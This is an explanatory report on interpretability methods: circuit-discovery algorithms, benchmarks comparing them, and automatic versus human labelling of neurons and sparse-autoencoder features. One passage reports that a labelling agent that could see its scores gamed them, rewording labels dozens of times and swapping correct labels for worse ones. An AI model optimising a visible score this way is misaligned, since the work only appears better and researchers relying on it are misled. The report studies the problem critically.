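ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Finding the nine-head circuit took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using a coarser graph that did not split the heads. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, even though GPT-2 small is a tiny model.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of the metric $M$ with respect to a component's output gives the change in $M$ for a tiny change in that output. Multiplying the gradient by the full difference between the corrupted and the clean output gives an estimate of what patching would do:

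$$\Delta M \approx \big(C(x') - C(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial C(x)}$$

$C(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt and $C(x')$ its output on the corrupted one. Suppose the output is two numbers that change from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1), and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The estimate is −1.5 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.1) = −0.45, so patching should lower the metric by about 0.45. For an edge, the estimate uses the gradient at the receiver's input instead. Scoring all edges takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. For GPT-2 small, that is three passes instead of about 33,000. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then ranks the edges and keeps the top ones.

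The estimate assumes that the metric changes in a straight line between the clean and the corrupted value, and it can fail badly when it does not. Let $x$ and $y$ be the outputs of two heads, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let a later layer compute

$$\min(x + y,\ 1)$$

Either head alone can keep the result at 1. At $x = y = 1$ a small change in either makes no difference, so both gradients are zero and attribution patching gives both heads a score of zero. ACDC misses one of the heads, because it deletes the first one it tests when the result doesn't change, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with such a gate, and ACDC found one of the two inputs while a gradient-based method found neither.

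ACDC can miss backup heads for a similar reason. Removing one changes little as long as the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues deliberately knocked out the name movers first, but ACDC does not.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by measuring the slope at several points. The most common version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the corrupted prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode its tokens) with those of the clean prompt in $Z$ steps, and averages the gradients:

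$$\Delta M \approx \big(C(x') - C(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial C}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{Z}(x - x')}$$

In the example, if both heads move from 0 to 1 in five equal steps, the gradient is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4 and zero at 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.4, so each head scores −0.4. With more steps, each score approaches −0.5, and together they account for the full drop of 1. Both heads get nonzero scores here because the method changes them together. It takes $Z$ times as much compute as plain attribution patching, and researchers usually set $Z$ to 5.

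### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on a common benchmark. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit it computes

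$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

The benchmark reports two averages across circuit sizes. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of $f$, so higher is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, and scored how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance.

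| Method | Runs of the model needed | CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CMD, indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | one per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | a fixed number | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | proportional to $Z$ | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | proportional to $Z$ × layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
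| Random scores | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across all tasks and models. Exact patching, in the first row, measures the quantity that the other methods only estimate, yet it was far worse on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few prompts because it runs so slowly. More fundamentally, they note that the effect of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

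Later entrants improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods and obtained the best CPR, though it entered only three of the eleven combinations of task and model. Another team noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so it recomputed the scores on many resamples and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. This gave very low CMD scores in most cases, but a score of 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain EAP had scored 0.09. As of November 2025, no single method was best in every case.

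The winning CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 2.43, which means that the circuits' preference for the right answer was on average more than twice as strong as the full model's. Such circuits leave out the components that weaken that preference. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding the components that promote a behaviour, and recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm. But CMD averages evenly over the share of edges, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges get only about a tenth of the weight, even though those are the circuits a person might hope to read.

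This may help explain a conflicting result. Mueller and colleagues did not include ACDC in their comparison, but Makou and colleagues ran it against EAP-IG on their copying task. At the circuit sizes ACDC produced, about 3–12% of the edges in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the edges it keeps may not form a working path. EAP-IG is faster, but it seems better at ranking edges than at producing a small circuit that works.

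### Results that depend on the settings

Conmy and colleagues measured how much ACDC's success depends on the metric and on the values that replace a deleted edge. They compared its output with reference circuits across a range of thresholds. The scores below are higher when the search recovers more of the reference edges and fewer others. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and about 0.5 is chance. The last two tasks use toy transformers compiled from known programs, so their reference circuits are certain.

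| Task | Corrupted values, KL | Corrupted values, task metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Share of x's in a list (compiled) | – | 0.68 | – | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

Corrupted values with KL divergence were clearly the best choice in GPT-2 small, but in the compiled networks corrupted values did poorly and zeros recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold. Someone studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit, so they cannot tell from the output which case applies.

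The 68 edges came from a run that used the task metric, the difference in probability between the right and wrong years, rather than KL divergence. The table also shows that, over the full range of thresholds, the task metric did no better than chance on greater-than, so the 68-edge result reflects one favourable setting.

Task metrics can mislead a search because a circuit can score higher than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference on the indirect object task, some of the circuits it found scored above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on their prompts. A search with this goal discards the negative name movers at every threshold. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it penalises a circuit for being either more or less confident than the model, though they call it only the least flawed metric they tried.

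Even the order of testing can affect the results. On a task about repeated sequences, ACDC did better when it tested each layer's heads in ascending order, though nothing about the network makes that order more correct than another.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the type of ablation, so a circuit may score well partly because the test uses the same type as the search. In MIB, which tests with corrupted values, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small when it also searched with corrupted values, and 0.29 when it searched with averages.

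### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even with good settings, a search may return a faithful circuit that is only one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Then they ran every subnetwork on its own.

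In one tiny network, researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 ways consistent with their activations. That makes more than 45,000 complete explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with each other. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five.

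It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity, and a language model may also have fewer because it has to do many things. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

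Makou and colleagues found interchangeable copying circuits in real language models, and this result is more reassuring. They tested whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. Each prompt contained five words, a target, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the correct continuation was the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each condition.

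Circuits for different bands contained different edges. But in the largest model, three circuits for the same band shared only 21–27% of their edges, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new samples of words. The edges that ACDC selected for only one band were not specialised for it, since adding them to a core shared by all conditions helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that one.

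To check whether this test could find a difference at all, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that in six of these models the two rules relied on different components. In those six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the test can detect a real difference.

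One of their results, from the largest model, fits less well. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained more of what the others needed. Their explanation is supported by a second task, matching a verb to its subject, where the asymmetry did not appear.

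The two studies point to different problems. When the selected edges vary from one search to the next, researchers can run the search several times and keep the edges that most runs select. This takes a lot of computation, as the 75 searches and the tuning of their thresholds used about 736 hours of GPU time. Repeated searches do not help with the hundreds of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for a single circuit, because those arise after localisation, when someone has to say what the components compute.

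### Decisions that people still make

A search algorithm runs only after a person has defined the problem, and the choice of prompts limits what the result can cover. Conmy and colleagues searched for the indirect-object circuit using 50 prompts from a single template. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model uses somewhat different circuits for other templates. If so, this search could not have detected the difference.

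The choice of corrupted prompts also matters, because the search finds only what differs between the two versions. Mueller and colleagues point out that if researchers replace one of the names with a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

People also choose the units that the algorithm searches over. Researchers studying by hand how a small transformer completes Python documentation found that one attention head did different jobs at two positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same model. To save time, they used a single node for all positions for each head's query, another for its key and another for its value, so the resulting circuit included the head but could not show that it had two jobs.

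Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small predicts gendered pronouns, such as "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". They defined the nodes themselves and used ACDC to search for the circuit. As Conmy and colleagues describe the study, the researchers gave separate nodes to five positions, including the name and the word "is", and grouped the remaining positions together. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the name with "That person".

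ACDC returned a circuit with an unexpected route, in which information about the name travelled to the word "is" and late heads picked it up from there. The component with the most incoming connections was an MLP layer at "is", a word that carries no information about gender. The researchers then confirmed that the late heads attend to "is" in the model's ordinary runs, and they tested the route further with path patching. A person tracing the circuit by hand might not have thought to look at that word. But ACDC could find the route only because the researchers had given "is" its own node, and they had to work out what the route meant themselves.

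Choosing positions is easy when all prompts have the same form. When their lengths differ, the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so a search cannot treat "position five" as one unit. In position-aware circuit discovery (Haklay et al., 2025), a person or a language model first marks the parts that play the same role in each prompt, such as the subject or the second name, and the algorithm then searches for edges between those parts. If a language model does the marking, it also automates part of the choice of units. A wrong boundary would affect every later step, but checking a sample of marked prompts takes a person far less time than tracing a circuit.

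In 2025, OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Automatic pruning then leaves circuits small enough for a person to read. ACDC and EAP-IG, by contrast, can return hundreds of edges between heads and MLP layers that are themselves hard to understand. However, reading the circuits of these specially trained sparse models does not by itself explain an ordinary model such as GPT-2 small.

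## Automatic labels for neurons and features, compared with human labels

ACDC finds a circuit but does not explain its parts. In May 2023, OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, with a score for each label. Later projects mostly kept this method but changed how the labels were scored. Whether human or automatic labels score higher depends largely on the scoring method.

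### Explain, simulate and score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used the fixed pipeline outlined earlier, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The explainer wrote each label from five 64-token excerpts, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The simulator used only the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. Software then correlated these predictions with the actual activations.

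If $a_i$ is the actual activation at token $i$, $s_i$ the predicted one, and a bar denotes an average, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose that a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the five words of "We met on Tuesday evening". The simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 if the label is "days of the week", which scores 0.97. It might predict 0, 0, 0, 2 and 10 if the label is "times of day", which scores 0.20.

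This score measures whether a label predicts activity, and says nothing about what the activity does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. It overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\ m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m(x, n{=}\mu),\ m(x))\big]}$$

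Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $D$ is the average difference between two sets of next-token probabilities, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. A score of 1 means the simulated values work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than the average. Because this test takes a lot of computation, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

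The scores on GPT-2 XL were low. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and fell in later layers. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the results, scores rose only slowly with the size of the model writing the labels and fell steeply with the size of the network being labelled, although OpenAI expected better models to write better labels.

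Human contractors also wrote labels for comparison. OpenAI judged GPT-4's labels worse than the human ones, but the human labels scored low too. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the labeller did badly, because the neuron may have no short description. OpenAI suggested that some neurons are highly polysemantic, although a claim from 2026 is that most neurons have one main meaning.

The researchers also looked for directions that were easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated the labeling and adjustment. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Some of that difference comes from the procedure itself, which adjusts each direction to raise its score. The result shows that directions with simple labels exist, but not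 that the network uses them.

### High-scoring labels that were wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that the label should cover and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

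Neurons were active on 64% of the words their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the words on which the neurons were active. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday. Another, labeled as responding to four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate, though the group's narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation.

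Part of this is a consequence of how OpenAI chose the test text. The score came from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is

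$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so the second figure, 50%, partly reflects weak activations that the labels were not meant to explain. This doesn't excuse the first figure, because if a label covers the word "Thursday", the neuron should show some activity on that word.

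The labels did even worse when the researchers intervened on the neurons. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL answers 2024. If a group of neurons encodes the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons that the researchers chose using the labels changed the answer about as often as random neurons. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words changed it much more often, so useful neurons existed, but the researchers missed them when they relied on the labels.

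Huang and colleagues also point out that many labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The score for such a label depends partly on how the scorer interprets it.

### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers more to label, and simulation is slow because the scorer must predict a number for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed a pipeline called Delphi that is cheaper to run. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give a language model 40 excerpts on which a feature is active and ask it for a label. Since a feature is inactive on almost all text, they use the label as a yes-or-no test of whether the feature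 is active.

In detection, a scoring model reads the label and decides for each of a set of excerpts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Suppose a feature responds to "so far" and "to date", and its label is "The phrase 'so far'":

| Sentence | Feature active? | Answer from the label |
|---|---|---|
| So far, nobody has complained. | yes | yes |
| It is her best result so far. | yes | yes |
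| Sales to date are above target. | yes | no |
| The station is not far away. | no | no |
| It was so cold that the pipes froze. | no | no |
| She moved to Leeds in March. | no | no |

Five of the six answers are right, so the detection score is 83%. With equal numbers of active and inactive sentences, guessing would score 50%.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scoring model receives sentences with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. In "It is her best result so far", it should accept a mark on "so" and reject one on "result". A label such as "the word 'so'" would pass this test but fail detection on the sentence about the pipes. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores.

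People rated how well 81 labels described the text that activated the features. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing.

Labels written from only the excerpts with the strongest activations were short and specific but failed on excerpts with weaker activations. Labels written from excerpts drawn evenly from the whole range of activations were sometimes so broad that they meant little. Testing labels only on strong activations hides their failures on weaker ones, so Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 inactive excerpts and 100 active ones, with ten from each tenth of the activation range.

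Detection and fuzzing measure only how well a label describes the text on which a feature is active. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. To score labels for such features, they amplified a feature while the model was writing and measured whether the resulting text made the label more predictable. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look meaningless may need labels that describe their effects on the model's output.

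### Fifty Delphi labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who took part in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research, checked Delphi's labels by hand. They took the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A good label had to be comprehensive, concise, clear about its limits, valid for weak activations and edge cases, and explicit about any effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these criteria:

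| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (too broad or too narrow) | 7 | a label that fits only the strongest activations |
| Missed effect on the output | 7 | a description of the input for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and times, for a feature about dates in event announcements |

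With 50 features, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, even if the first 50 are typical of the layer. The three unclear labels were technically correct, so 16 of the 50 labels misdescribed the feature or left out something important.

Delphi cannot detect the seven missed output effects because it does not use data on which words a feature makes more likely. A better explainer model given the same excerpts would not fix this. Better sampling could reduce the sensitivity problems, and a different instruction might be enough to fix the overlong labels.

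### The same features labelled by an agent and by experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these errors. It could retrieve text from any part of a feature's activation range, write test sentences, look up which words the feature promoted, and amplify the feature while Gemma generated text. When a feature that seemed to be about video stayed inactive on the agent's sentences about music videos, the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. It also corrected an error by Delphi, which had attributed a feature's activity to the word "on" when the feature responded to nouns about television.

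For comparison, experts in mechanistic interpretability wrote labels using Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. They could test their own prompts and amplify features, just as the agent could. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the labels for both automatic methods and scored the labels of all three. These are the averages over 27 features:

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three | Best label |
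|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

To compute the embedding score, a model turns the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers and compares them. The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages of all three scores. The experts scored 16 points below Delphi on the average and 27 points below it on detection.

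Delphi and the agent each wrote the best label for 13 features, so the difference between them is too small to rank them. The experts did worse too consistently for it to be chance, but 27 features from one layer of one small model are little evidence of whether they would do worse elsewhere.

The agent could see the scores while it worked, and this seems to have harmed its labels. In one run it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of 2%, without running any more experiments. In several other runs it found a correct label, then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used its tool for amplifying features, because evidence about effects on the output did not raise the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring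 one beat both Delphi and the agent.

### Why the experts scored lower

The simplest explanation of the SPAR result is that people write worse labels than models do, but other comparisons give this mixed support. OpenAI judged human labels to be better than GPT-4's, while Paulo and colleagues found that labels by a person, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test on artificial neurons with known answers, in which judges slightly preferred the labels from MAIA, an agent that labels neurons in vision models, to people's. None of these studies found people as far behind as the SPAR comparison did.

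The result for one of the 27 features suggests that the scorer was at fault. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

If half of the test sentences were inactive, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the longer label's low score is much more likely to come from Claude Haiku 4.5 having trouble applying the label than from a flaw in the label itself. Applied correctly, the longer label accepts every sentence that the shorter one accepts, so it could lose points only on inactive sentences that contain "thus far" or "to date". Such sentences would have to make up 77% of the inactive ones to lower the score by 38.5 points. A more complete label could also have raised the score by no more than 2.5 points, because the shorter label was already that close to a perfect score.

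Another human label, about grammatical words in non-standard uses, scored 30.5% on detection. Guessing would score about 50%, so the label led the scorer to wrong answers, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it manually. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the experts' label described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input text and scored 85.5%. Detection does not test claims about what comes next, so the experts got no credit for the more useful half of their label.

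The embedding scores support the same conclusion. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on this measure, the only one that doesn't require a language model to apply the label. The large gap appears only where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to interpret what someone else had written. This is weak evidence, though, because Paulo and colleagues found that embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

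Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves are also a problem. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier, and a label that covers all of them needs qualifications that confuse the scorer. Perhaps many features have no clean meaning, so that no label can score well. To examine this, they grouped the features by how much of their activity falls on a single token:

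| Share of activity on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

All three methods do worst on the most diffuse features, as one would expect if those features lack a simple meaning. But this doesn't explain why the experts scored lower than the machines. They were 19.5 points behind Delphi on the features with the clearest pattern and 16.7 points behind on the most diffuse. (The post states that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse, which these figures don't show.)

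The best-supported explanation of the gap is therefore that the scoring method favors crude labels, while unclear features help explain why everyone's scores fall. This doesn't show that the human labels are better. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better by five criteria, but they chose those criteria, and the experts wrote their labels with them in mind. In a fairer test, people who had written none of the labels would predict activations from all three sets without knowing the source of each. Repeating the scoring with a stronger model would be easier and would show how much of the gap is due to Claude Haiku 4.5.

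### Good scores in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the standard procedure on Pythia models, a family of open language models in several sizes, both before and after randomising the weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. In many settings, the automatic labels scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones.

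Features in a random network can have accurate labels because the network's activations still depend on the words in the text it receives. For example, a feature could respond to the word "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing. The label "Tuesday" would be accurate, but it wouldn't describe a learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend running a random network as a routine control, since a high average score alone doesn't show that the features matter to the model.

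Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined a closely related score, in which one language model labels features and another uses the labels to predict when the features will be active. The score was highly repeatable, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repeats on the same autoencoder, but it did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin also could not check it on artificial data with known features, because those features have no meaning that a language model could describe in words.

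### Functions with known answers

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this difficulty by writing the functions themselves. Their benchmark has more than 2,000 functions, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings, and simulated neurons that respond to a topic. Some have a hidden exception. For example, one returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". The labeller can run a function on inputs but cannot see how it works. It then describes the function, and the researchers compare the description with what the function does.

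The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure is from 2023 and says little about current models. The benchmark's comparison of methods is probably more durable. For the functions that respond to topics and the functions that look up facts, GPT-4 worked from ten examples taken from lists that people had compiled, from its own experiments, or from both:

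| What GPT-4 worked from | Topics | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Given examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Its own experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Given examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Working alone, the agent tended to start with common words such as "apple" or "dog", which are no use for identifying a function that responds only to *The New York Times*. Giving it examples helped it choose where to start, and experiments then helped it get the facts right. It still tended to describe the general rule and miss the exception, which may be the important part for someone looking for unusual behaviour in a model.

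FIND also shows that tests of verbal descriptions can be lenient. For functions on strings, GPT-4 wrote both a description and a program. The program gave exactly the right outputs for 23% of the functions, while the description passed for 82%. To pass, a description only had to help another model pick the function's real behaviour out of three options. Detection is also a lenient test, since a vague label can be enough to separate active text from unrelated text.

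### Revising labels over several rounds

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system with one agent that finds features and another that explains them. The explaining agent starts with a label from a single pass. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises it where it scored badly.

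After up to four revisions of each label, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked whether the original or a revised one ranked first. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that revision consistently improves on a single pass.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each original label may have been compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. By that standard, the result for Claude, from only 60 features, is barely above chance, and GPT-4o mini's original labels came first more often than chance would predict. A run that stopped early would have fewer revisions and a lower chance level, so the true comparison is somewhat more favourable to the revised labels. Comparing only the original and final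 labels, on prompts not used in the revision, would be more informative.

Individual cases are more convincing. The first label for one feature in a Gemma-2 model described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent then tested the feature and found that it responded to informal French phrasing, which all four revised labels included. Anyone can check this by giving the model informal French and informal English on the same subject.

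For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored about equally well. The agent reported both and marked the feature as polysemantic, whereas a pipeline that has to return one label would hide the conflict. The system also logs every prompt and score, so a person can see how it reached a label and which alternatives it rejected.

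### The cost of labelling one layer

The SPAR agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The autoencoder that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied has 16,384 features for a single layer of a small model. At that rate, labelling all of them would cost about $6,400 to $27,900, and labelling a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million.

The fixed pipeline is far cheaper than the agent. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200, or about $3 for this layer's 16,384. Scoring costs more, at $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing, so labels and both scores for the whole layer would cost about $210. The agent costs at least 30 times as much, though the comparison is rough because the prices are for different models. A person who spent ten minutes on each feature would need about 2,700 hours.

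Since the agent scored no better than Delphi on average, running it on every feature would be hard to justify. It would make more sense to run Delphi on every feature and give the agent, or a person, only the features that Delphi labeled wrongly. But detection and fuzzing scores don't reliably identify those features. Delphi's label for the feature that anticipates words about applications scored 85.5% even though it missed what the feature does.

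## A researcher and AI agents read the same neurons again

A human-written description of a neuron can also go unquestioned for years. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neuron 4e:55, unit 55 in layer 4e of the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1. They said it responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a phrase that *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity.

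Cammarata, who later started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL, withdrew this reading on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability start-up Goodfire. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that the cats and the cars share. He also claims that most neurons in modern language models have one main function, and that researchers can therefore study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder.

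### From one image grid to a whole network

Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) reproduces the passage describing how the new reading began. Cammarata opened a grid of pictures of cats and cars that he had seen hundreds of times. For the first time, he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing the grid might show, and the answer seemed obvious almost at once.

Other images offer some support. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) mentions pool tables, a dobermann and a snail's shell, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds flames and foxes:

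| Image | Neuron active? | Expected if it detects cats and cars | Expected if it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped flames | yes | no | yes |
| Pool table | yes | no | yes |
| Fox's face | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Dobermann's face | no | no | unclear |
| Snail's shell | no | no | no |

The flames and the pool table are the best evidence for the V shape, because nobody would have predicted them from the old description. Rounded shapes also push the neuron's activation the other way, which the old description does not explain. The snail's shell does not help us choose between the two readings, since both predict no response.

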